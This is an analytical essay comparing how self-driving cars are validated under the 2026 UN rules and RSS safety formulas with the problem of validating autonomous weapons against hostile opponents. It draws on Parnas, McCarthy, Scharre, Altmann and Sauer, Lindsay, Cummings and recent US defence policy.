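# Why methods for validating self-driving cars fail against armed opponents

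## How self-driving cars are validated and what the method assumes

Validation means gathering evidence that a system will do what its users need, safely enough, in the conditions where they will use it. For a self-driving car, the evidence has to cover a machine that steers, brakes and decides how to move among other road users, often with no driver to correct it. Governments and carmakers took roughly ten years to agree on what such evidence should look like. Cars went into service in the meantime, and private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency count reported by CTV News.

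On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. Two treaties govern international vehicle rules, so the same technical requirements exist in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and each member decides how to write it into its own law. According to the vote record in *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs' online archive, the United States, China and Russia all voted for the 1998 version. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 agreement's members of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

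Both versions set the safety standard by comparison with a human driver. An automated driving system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to the draft as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, when it wrote to the US regulator. AUTOCRYPT's company blog post *The UN GTR for ADS* paraphrases the aim as preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN Regulation No. 157 of 2021, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, uses the same phrase: an activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (copy at the legal database Lexploria).

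The words "foreseeable" and "preventable" both limit what a manufacturer must answer for. The car must be able to handle reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users, but failing to handle other behaviour does not count against it. A collision is preventable if a competent and careful driver would have avoided it in the same situation.

No driving test settles whether a car meets this standard. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on audited management, a documented argument for safety, and monitoring after release, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The manufacturer makes a case and the authority examines it. Such a case takes four things for granted about the other people on the road:

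1. They follow the same rules as the automated car.
2. They also want to avoid a collision.
3. Their behaviour as a population stays stable, so that past frequencies are a guide to future ones.
4. Anyone who wants data on that behaviour can collect it openly.

### A van pulls out: from the design domain to the road test

A manufacturer first specifies the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the January draft, lists what the description must contain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and surrounding traffic. For example, a system might be designed for motorways, in daylight or darkness but not in snow, at up to 110 km/h. Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* explains that a system may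 be active only within its domain. The manufacturer sets the limits and can change them. If the car does badly in fog, the manufacturer can exclude fog from the domain, and then has to show only that the system recognises fog and hands over or stops safely.

Engineers assemble the situations that the car will meet inside this domain. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, sorts them into normal, critical and failure scenarios. One of the most common on a motorway is the cut-in. For example, an automated car is doing 108 km/h in the middle lane when a van doing 90 km/h in the slow lane pulls out in front of it to pass a lorry. An early European draft clause, reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), requires the automated vehicle to keep enough space ahead of it and to restore that space when another vehicle cuts into it.

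Four numbers describe most of a cut-in: the speed of each vehicle, the gap between them when the van crosses the line, and the van's sideways speed. Engineers learn which values are realistic from recordings of real traffic, made by instrumented cars, roadside cameras or drones. This step assumes open data, meaning that the van driver and the thousands of others in the datasets have no reason to hide how they change lanes. Officials can list what road users do for the same reason. An annex to the UN regulation sets out behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 the experts drafting it discussed whether the formal definition of road users should include animals, and whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

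Simulation comes next, because twenty values for each of the four numbers give 160,000 versions of the van's manoeuvre, far more than anyone could stage with real vehicles. The manufacturer also has to show that the simulator is credible, which means knowing where its results match reality and where they do not.

Recordings become unrealistic once the automated car brakes or swerves, because the drivers around it would no longer do what they did in the recording. Engineers therefore use a driver model to control the van and the cars behind. These simulated drivers slow down when a gap shrinks and give way when a crash looks likely. This builds the second assumption, that drivers share an interest in avoiding the collision, into the software.

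The engineers then need a standard for judging the outcome, and Regulation 157 offers model drivers. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two of them, which separate preventable from unpreventable cases in three types of motorway event. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the parameters of one. This model driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² and at most at 6 m/s², keeps a 2-metre margin at standstill, and assumes that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s².

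A little arithmetic with these figures gives an idea of how much depends on the van driver's next move. In metres per second the automated car is doing 30 and the van 25. Suppose first that the van pulls out and holds its speed. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second:

- during the reaction time the car gains 5 × 0.75 ≈ 3.8 m on the van;
- while braking at 6 m/s² to the van's speed it gains another 5² / (2 × 6) ≈ 2.1 m.

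A gap of about 6 metres is therefore just enough to avoid contact, or 8 with the 2-metre margin. Now suppose that the van pulls out and at once brakes to a halt, as hard as the model allows:

- the car needs 30 × 0.75 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 97.5 m to stop;
- the van needs 25² / (2 × 7) ≈ 44.6 m.

The gap now has to be about 53 metres, before any margin. Both results leave out the fraction of a second the brakes take to build up force. The first gap is about one car length and the second is more than ten, although the automated car is the same in both cases. A tester can treat the second case as rare because a driver who stops dead in front of a faster vehicle is likely to be hurt. The 7 m/s² figure further limits how badly the model driver must expect others to behave.

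The verdict on each simulated run depends on what duties the drivers owed each other, and therefore on shared rules. In the 2026 implementation, the model driver brakes only if four conditions hold, one of which is that the van's rear is already ahead of the car's front. While the two vehicles are side by side, the van driver must look before changing lanes. If he fails to, and no competent driver in the car could have avoided the collision, the tester classifies it as unpreventable. The January draft of the UN regulation included the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system), and an authority can apply the word "cause" only if it can divide duties between the two drivers. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argued in its comments on the draft that a system that takes over the driver's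 role should be held to a driver's standards. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety expresses the same idea as a mathematical model of safe distances and duties.

The new regulation leaves manufacturers more freedom here than Regulation 157 did. Under guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, argue from the system's behaviour, or do both. It must explain how it defined a competent and careful driver, including how it considered national differences. Two manufacturers could therefore disagree about which cut-ins are preventable. In a letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised concerns about the human-driver clause and called for requirements that an authority can assess and verify.

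Engineers then test a handful of the 160,000 versions on a closed track. A soft dummy vehicle can play the van, and the engineers can repeat one cut-in until they know whether the car brakes when the simulator predicted it would. A mismatch casts doubt on every simulated run that relied on the same part of the simulator. On public roads, the test team cannot stage a cut-in, so it drives and waits for one. Road tests expose the car to things the engineers did not think to put in the simulator, such as a van with a ladder hanging off the back, or low sun on a wet road. Gardner notes that none of these methods is sufficient alone.

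### The safety case and what happens after release

The manufacturer gathers all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk inside its design domain. It rests on narrower claims, such as that the car handles cut-ins at least as well as a competent and careful driver. Simulation results, track measurements and road logs support each of these. Authorities can audit the company, question whether the tests are suitable and ask for more.

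Some risk always remains, since a van can pull out so late that nobody could stop in time. The safety case must show that this residue is small, and the UN rules set no number for it, as Sidley points out. The usual way to estimate it is to weight each kind of event by how often it happens:

expected collisions per million km = Σ (frequency of event *i* per million km) × (chance of a collision in event *i*)

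In an invented example, very close cut-ins happen 50 times per million kilometres and the car collides in one of every 10,000, so they add 0.005 collisions per million kilometres, or one per 200 million kilometres. If such cut-ins became ten times as common, the rate would rise to one per 20 million kilometres, even though the car had not changed. The left-hand factor in the sum depends on how other drivers behave, and the manufacturer takes it from past traffic. The multiplication therefore relies on the third assumption, that these statistics stay stable.

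The method has gaps even for ordinary traffic, and the officials who wrote the regulation are still working on them. Papers from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises include a British list of requirements that have no matching assessment in the regulation. A Japanese paper concerns cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. It is hard to see how such a car reached a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. Its safety case has to rely more on observed behaviour, and therefore on having observed the right situations.

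Monitoring starts once the car is on sale or in service. According to Holzer, the manufacturer must report accidents, critical situations and safety-relevant software faults to the authorities, along with regular figures for distance, operating time and incidents. The car carries a recorder whose data investigators can retrieve in a standard format. Since crashes are rare, officials also look for earlier warning signs, such as a shrinking distance to the vehicle ahead, which a fleet operator can act on before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested several measurements on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

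Monitoring also makes the third assumption less demanding, because traffic behaviour can then change to some extent. If drivers learned that robotaxis always give way and began to cut in more sharply, the manufacturer could see the change in the reports, re-estimate the frequencies and update the software. This works only if behaviour shifts more slowly than the manufacturer can measure it and respond, and if the incidents behind the early reports don't do too much harm.

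### Armed opponents and autonomous weapons

An armed opponent is a hostile force that gains from the system's failure, hides its methods and can change them. The term covers both a state's armed forces and an insurgent group with small drones. It does not cover reckless or drunk drivers, who may be just as dangerous but gain nothing from a crash.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor finds a radar, then dives on it. Another is a ship's gun set to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank by video link is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its electronics, because a person chose the tank. A commander who fields an autonomous weapon, like the buyer of a self-driving car, needs evidence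 that it will do its job in the stated conditions without causing unintended harm. A weapon's job includes attacking some of the people and machines it meets and sparing the rest.

The hardest case is an encounter between two such systems from opposing sides. Suppose two states are in a tense dispute over a strait, and each has uncrewed patrol boats that may defend themselves. Each navy has tested its boats thoroughly, but only against its own idea of the other's boats, since neither would lend the other one to practise with. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing net. The other side's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the first boat's radio. The first boat's software treats jamming as a sign that a missile will follow, and fires. Both systems may have worked as designed, and the exchange may be over before an officer can pick up a telephone. Commanders on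 each side would then learn that the other had opened fire, or had seemed to, and would have to decide how to respond while more boats converged. An interaction that nobody foresaw, and that the navies could not have tested for together, might start a war or widen one.

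## Three views on whether the methods can be carried over to war

The two navies in the strait had tested their boats much as a carmaker tests a car. Some computer scientists and political scientists think that no amount of such testing would have predicted the exchange of fire, because neither navy had the other's boat to test against. Others expect better simulators, mathematical proofs and test ranges to solve the problem. The current leaders of the US military argue that waiting for better evidence also carries risks, and that a force does better to field its weapons early and correct them in use.

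The dispute is older than modern machine learning. Its clearest statement is still a set of essays from 1985 about software for missile defence.

### The encounter cannot be validated in advance

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed at a system that would detect a missile attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. Software would have to direct all this because people could not do it fast enough. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. He did not object to weapons research as such, but he resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter.

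Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from the reason software is harder to trust than most engineering. A steel beam that holds at 10 tonnes and at 12 will hold at 11, because a small change in load produces a small change in bending. Software comes with no such guarantee. One changed digit can send a program down a branch that nobody has tried, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to try them all. In practice, programmers make software reliable by running it in realistic conditions and repairing what breaks. Parnas argued that missile defence would deprive them of each thing they need for this:

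1. Knowledge of the enemy's weapons. A program that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, which determine how it recognises a missile, how often it reads its sensors and what it discards as noise. The attacker knows the real missiles and decoys, and can change some of them on the day of battle. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.
2. A realistic test. After even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft, engineers test it on the ground and then in flight, where they can come close to battle conditions. Faults still turn up in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to get even that far with missile defence.
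3. Time for repairs. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such repairs in the field. A missile war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes.

Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for believing the system would work. He did not predict that it would fail. The following year, in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that a country that cannot trust its missile defence cannot give up its nuclear deterrent, so the programme would not achieve its purpose even if the code happened to be correct.

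Parnas had seen software keep working after losing some of its parts only where designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, components failed rarely and independently of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An attacker can upset all four conditions at once by striking many components together in an unprecedented way. A carmaker also relies on past frequencies and independent failures when it estimates collisions per million kilometres.

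Parnas had already defended his argument in a 1985 public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, built a university course around it. When an opponent pointed to the size and complexity of the space shuttle's software, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch, whereas a president cannot call Moscow to postpone a war. He also said that his case did not depend on the size of the program. Bowyer's comparison of six computer systems suggests that it depends instead on the combination of difficulties in missile defence. Only missile defence had every complication on Bowyer's list, including an adversary who controls how the encounter begins. A chess program, for example, has an opponent who wants to fool it but no split-second deadlines, while a telephone exchange has such deadlines but no such opponent.

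The enemy's systems are as hidden from the developers of an autonomous patrol boat as they were from the SDI engineers. But a navy can test far more than those engineers could, because it can sail the boat in real weather against its own vessels. It may also have months of service in which to repair faults, unless the critical fault appears in the first encounter with the enemy. Parnas's argument therefore applies most strongly to first encounters, and less to a weapon that fights the same enemy every day.

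*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) extended the case from missile defence to autonomous weapons in general. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, assumed for the sake of argument that such a weapon does its job lawfully under most conditions. Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a military system exists because of an adversary, and that adds ways to fail which the plant's engineers need not consider to the same degree. The enemy can break into the software, feed it false data, or exploit any behaviour it has learned to predict, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Each side also knows little about the other and has to act quickly, and their systems may interact in ways that neither foresaw.

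Two of these dangers call for opposite design choices. Rivals do not show each other their algorithms, so neither can work out how the two will interact. A force could reduce such surprises by making its weapon predictable, but that would show the enemy how to manipulate it. Suppose one of the navies published the rule that its boats treat jamming as a sign that a missile is coming. The other navy could then avoid jamming them by accident, but it could also jam them on purpose to make them fire when that would help its own cause.

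Scharre's example from civilian life is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An automated program sold a large holding in 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. Researchers and officials disagree about the causes, and American prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market with algorithms of his own. Regulators responded with more automatic halts to trading, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 such halts took effect. Scharre points out that armed forces have no regulator above them to halt the fighting in this way.

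Scharre measures the danger by what he calls damage potential, the harm a system can do between the moment it goes wrong and the moment a person corrects it. If an operator has to approve each shot, that harm may stop at one shot. An autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon of the same type could have the same fault. He thinks that better design, testing and training can reduce this risk but never remove it. He recommends that militaries keep a person in a position to intervene wherever they can, rather than a ban.

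The physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer go further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagine a political crisis in which two swarms of autonomous weapons wait close to each other. A swarm that hesitates may lose everything to the one that strikes first, so its software must respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden but harmless move by the other side for an attack. They argue that, by the nature of military conflict, nobody can test or train for such an interaction beforehand or think through all its possible outcomes.

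They also draw a comparison with the Cold War, when early-warning systems on both sides gave false reports of nuclear attacks. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake. In September 1983, the Soviet system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five and reported a malfunction. Officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check a report of ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers, but two swarms at close range would leave no time for such a check.

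Altmann and Sauer conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons by treaty. They considered an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or prevent encounters between such weapons, but thought none would sign because they would have to give up too much capability. Their reasoning has a gap, because being unable to foresee how two untested systems will interact does not mean that the interaction will usually end in escalation. Many encounters might die down on their own. Altmann and Sauer claim only that escalation could happen, and they cite trading programs and online sellers' pricing programs that have spiraled out of control in the same way. These examples show that there is a risk but not how large it is, so it is hard to weigh against any benefit. They also grant that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides.

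Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the success of commercial AI. He describes machine learning as automated prediction, which uses stored information to fill in missing information, as when a program labels a photograph or plans a route. Predictions are useful only to people who have good data and agree on what they want. Companies can get both because they work inside institutions, which are the rules people make to cooperate, such as technical standards, contracts and courts. A ride-sharing firm can automate its routes and bills because maps follow a standard format and past journeys resemble future ones.

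The four assumptions behind car validation are institutions in this sense, or products of them. Traffic law gives drivers common duties, the threat of injury and liability gives them a common interest, and peace lets anyone with a camera record how they behave. Lindsay argues that war tends to break out where such institutions are absent or have failed. He compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. War comes close to meeting only one, a tolerance for error, and not even that in hostage rescues or nuclear operations. Another condition is that what the system has to learn should not change quickly. Lindsay observes that if AI speeds up war, as enthusiasts expect, AI weapons will undermine a condition of their own success.

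Some of his other points are dated. One of the eight conditions rules out tasks with long chains of reasoning, but AI systems have become much better at those since 2023. Better models do not remove the problems of scarce data and a changing enemy, however, because these are features of war itself.

Lindsay does not share the fear of robot armies because he thinks they "may be simply impossible". War always has some regularity, and automation can work where geography, doctrine or routine keeps a problem stable. He expects most automation to be in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. This is only mildly reassuring, since a government may field a weapon in conditions where it cannot work well and then discover this in a crisis.

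### The methods can be repaired

Commander Offutt, the missile-defence programme's deputy director for battle management, answered Parnas within weeks. The New York Times (1985) reported that he wanted a "realistic testing program" and was convinced that computer simulation of possible events could provide one.

A fuller reply survives in unsigned drafts in the files of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist. McCarthy clearly wrote them, since a letter of 31 July 1985 under his name and address repeats their wording (McCarthy 1985). In the drafts, *Computing for SDI*, he denies that any law of computer science prevents people from making a program reliable if they cannot test it in wartime. Engineers already make dependable software for emergencies that are too dangerous or too expensive to stage. They can simulate an environment harsher than the real one is likely to be, and they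 can prove mathematically that parts of a program are correct and have a computer check the proofs.

McCarthy's favourite precedent was the program AT&T introduced when the American telephone network changed to electronic switching. It was at least as long as the software officials were predicting for missile defence, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. McCarthy (August 1985) wrote in *Statement on SDI* that it was close to 50 million lines long. He also complained that the critics were attacking a design that did not exist. Nobody had yet decided what the sensors and weapons would be, so nobody could know what the software had to do.

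Three further points in McCarthy's notes and letters deserve more attention than they usually get:

- The attacker has software problems too. Decoys and other devices for getting past a defence depend on programs that are hard to debug, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the real defence either.
- A defence need not be perfect to deter. An enemy who thinks it might work has a reason to hold back.
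- Most leftover faults will never matter. McCarthy (1987) wrote to the *Stanford Daily* that if engineers have tested a system well, a single attack is unlikely to trigger the bugs that remain.

McCarthy was right that an untested system is not necessarily unreliable, and Parnas's argument is strongest as a claim about what people can justifiably believe. The telephone precedent is weaker than it looks, because callers have no interest in placing the exact combination of calls that would bring the network down, whereas an attacker would want to find the equivalent. The claim about leftover bugs has the same weakness. It holds if attacks resemble a random draw from the situations that engineers tested, but an enemy does not choose attacks at random.

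Parnas had also answered the appeal to proofs. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and here the specification would have to describe an attack whose details the enemy decides. Since nobody could state the requirements, he did not know what such a proof "would mean if I had it". McCarthy partly conceded this when he wrote that the programs must adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. The proof would then have to cover every kind of attack the program might need to adapt to, and someone would still have to decide which kinds to include.

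McCarthy's remark about the attacker's software is only partly reassuring. An enemy with unreliable software is worse at exploiting yours, which helps in a fight. But that unreliability makes matters worse in the strait, because two poorly understood systems are then reacting to each other.

Other members of the advisory panel defended the programme on grounds of design. At the debate, Charles Seitz argued that the choice of architecture matters far more than programming technique. If designers arrange the defence as a hierarchy of largely separate modules, he said, they can build and test each one by itself. Bowyer, admittedly simplifying, sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it", and thinks most students will conclude that Seitz did not refute Parnas's argument. Modules make testing easier, but they help less with failures that arise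 from the interaction between the two sides' finished systems.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for repair. Mary Cummings was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and now studies autonomous systems at George Mason University. Because armed forces seldom reveal how their AI performs, she uses the public crash records of self-driving cars in San Francisco. The two most common kinds of crash emerged only after the companies had put their cars on real streets, and simulation had not prepared them for either. She concludes that nobody can bring an AI system that learns from data into successful use through simulation alone. This view is hard to reconcile with Offutt's confidence and, to a lesser extent, with McCarthy's.

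Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI, perhaps sharing the cost with companies. She also wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to write specific test protocols instead of general principles. Self-driving cars still depend on remote staff to help them when they get into difficulty, but many weapons act too fast for anyone to supervise them that way. She therefore proposes "meaningful human certification", in which qualified people examine a weapon thoroughly before it goes into use.

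Cummings rejects a general ban as impractical, since the AI in a weapon may be the same AI that runs a household device or plans an airliner's route. But she considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons because it is unpredictable and reasons unreliably. Much of her evidence comes from models of 2020 to 2024, including GPT-4, and her remarks on mathematics no longer describe the best systems, which now solve research problems. Her concern about unpredictability does not depend on how well models score, because a model that performs very well on average can still act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

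Test ranges would find faults that simulators miss. On a range the weapon uses its real sensors in real dust and low sun, so testers will notice if a gun detects targets that aren't there. But carmakers learned so much in San Francisco because the other drivers were there too, behaving as they always do. On a range, colleagues or machines stand in for the enemy. Cummings also points out that airlines solved the problems of cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, and that carmakers now refuse to share theirs. Allied forces might be persuaded to share their reports, but the two opposing navies in the strait would have to share with each other.

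### Field it, watch it and correct it

The US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, argues against waiting in its AI strategy, which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out in a memorandum in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users intend. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with certification, contracting and hiring rules. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Commercial AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.

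The impatience rests on a theory that weapons improve through use. Units try the new system in the field and report to developers within days, and the department wins by "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". The plan still includes testing. One of the strategy's seven lead projects is to build better simulations of fighting against AI-equipped enemies, and another has elite units experiment with ways of fighting "with and against" AI. But most of the evidence is to come after the weapon is in use. The UN rules for cars also require monitoring after release, but as a supplement to a safety case that the manufacturer has already made.

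Hegseth had put the point more bluntly in a November 2025 speech carried by PBS, saying that an 85 per cent solution in soldiers' hands today is far better than an unachievable perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing". An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations restates his argument as accepting more risk when buying weapons in order to reduce the risk to forces in operations. By January he was describing barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument as secretary of defense in 2001, when he said that the United States would probably deploy some missile defences before it had finished testing them. He argued that even a defence that did not work properly would make an enemy think twice.

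These officials' position depends on something like the claim that no weapon was ever fully validated against its enemy, though none of them quite says so. If complete validation were possible, skipping it would be reckless. Surprisingly, some of the best support comes from Parnas, who reported that faults in aircraft software still appeared in battle after thorough flight tests, and that programmers made military software reliable by fixing it in the field.

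The American Patriot air-defence missile illustrates both the premise and its limits. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their crews then regained control before more were lost, which is what a policy of watching and correcting should achieve. Yet Scharre also reports that Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so the United States took the missile to war despite warnings from its peacetime exercises.

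The harm from delay is simple to calculate. In an invented example, an army is losing 10 soldiers a month to small drones and has a new automatic gun that would stop the drones. During six more months of tests, 60 soldiers would die. If the army fielded the gun now, undiscovered faults would kill 15 people before the developers corrected them. Fielding it now would save a net 45 lives, and a commander who insisted on the tests would find that decision hard to justify.

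If there is also a small chance that one of those faults widens the war and kills 100,000 people, and the tests would have caught it, the expected losses from fielding early exceed the gain once that chance is above 45 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,200. Nobody knows how to estimate such a small probability for an encounter that has never happened. Deaths from delay, by contrast, are recorded by name every month. This difference in visibility favours early fielding, whichever choice is actually riskier.

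The example also shows that the department's reasoning is strongest for an army already at war. Such an army loses people daily, sees its weapons' faults quickly, and has already suffered much of the harm that escalation would bring. In peacetime or in a tense crisis, delay does less harm and a single bad encounter could do far more. The strategy does not make this distinction, and Hegseth asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

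The department could make a stronger argument for early fielding. If Parnas and Altmann and Sauer are right that no test can reveal how two hostile systems will interact, then six more months of testing will not reveal it, and the army will have lost 60 soldiers for nothing. On that premise the army has to decide whether to field the system at all, rather than when, which is why Altmann and Sauer end by calling for a treaty.

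Correcting a system in use also assumes that people notice its faults. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how users commonly trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, after it has improved. While they trust it too much, they are less likely to look for its errors. Horowitz, whose subject is nuclear weapons, expects growing experience to reduce this bias and notes that armed forces are often slow to adopt new tools. A policy of installing new models within 30 days works against both sources of caution. It would speed up adoption and repeatedly give operators a system they had not yet learned to doubt.

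### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over six questions of fact, and the answers may well differ between a long war and a first encounter.

1. Do hostile forces share any rules that a tester can count on? Altmann and Sauer stress that no authority stands above states to enforce them. Lindsay replies that enemies observed some mutual limits even in the world wars. A rule that both navies reliably kept could do for their boats some of what the van driver's duty to look does for a self-driving car.
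2. Does the other side want to avoid the accident? Scharre's contrast between a power plant and a weapon assumes an enemy who is out to make the system fail. Two governments in a crisis may both dread a war, even while their boats are built to sink each other.
3. Is the enemy's behaviour stable enough for statistics? The Department of War intends to change its own systems faster than an opponent can adapt. If the opponent does the same, each side's records of the other could be out of date within weeks.
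4. How much can a force learn about systems that the enemy conceals? Parnas assumed that the decisive details would stay hidden until the attack. The department is betting on intelligence, and one of its projects aims to turn technical findings about foreign equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".
5. What happens to an estimate of reliability when someone is searching for the failures? McCarthy's leftover bugs are harmless if they come up by chance. A fault that occurs once in a million random trials could occur every time once an enemy has found it.
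6. What can tests establish without the real enemy? Cummings's ranges could show whether a weapon sees properly and whether it stops when ordered to. A commander would still need to know how far those results carry over to a meeting with a machine that was never on the range.

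## Shared rules on the road and between armed forces

Traffic law lets engineers prove things about a self-driving car that they could never establish by road testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and would have to start again after any change to its software. Their alternative, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the care that one driver owes another. The formulas are based on five ordinary rules: not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, not insisting on right of way, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

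### A provably safe distance

The simplest formula covers two cars in a single lane. The car behind must keep a gap of at least

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

where

- *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car ahead;
- *ρ* (rho) is the response time, the delay before the car behind starts to brake;
- *a* is the most that it might accelerate during this delay;
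- *b* is the least braking that it will then apply;
- *B* is the hardest braking that it must expect from the car ahead.

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers during its response time, on the pessimistic assumption that it was speeding up. The third is its braking distance. The last is how far the car ahead travels before it stops, which reduces the gap needed. If the sum is negative, *d* is zero.

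The proof starts with a gap between the two cars that is larger than *d*. Before the cars can touch, the gap must shrink to *d*, and at that moment the car behind must begin its response. The formula guarantees that it can stop in time, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than *B*. The car behind keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The same reasoning then applies again, so the cars never collide.

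Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. A car in heavy traffic works out its duty to each nearby road user separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. If all road users fulfil their duties, nobody causes a crash, a result they call "utopia".

For example, let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, braking of at least 4 m/s² by the car behind and of at most 8 m/s² by the car ahead:

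- before braking, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s;
- it then needs 21² / (2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 m to stop;
- the car ahead covers 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while stopping.

The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

If the car ahead can stop instantly, the 25 metres are no longer subtracted, and the safe gap grows to about 65 metres. RSS deliberately excludes this case because roads would carry far less traffic if every driver allowed for it. At this speed, counting 5 metres for each car, one lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this exclusion a "no comet" assumption. If a comet instantly stops the car ahead, the car behind may run into it, but the maker of the car behind is not to blame.

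Now suppose the car ahead turns round and drives straight at the automated car at 20 m/s. The RSS formula for cars that meet head-on, with the same figures for both, gives a safe distance of about 131 metres, since each needs about 65 metres to stop. That distance is safe only if both cars brake. If only the automated car brakes, it stops and the other car still hits it. Starting farther apart only delays the impact, which comes after about 22 seconds from 500 metres away and about 47 seconds from a kilometre away.

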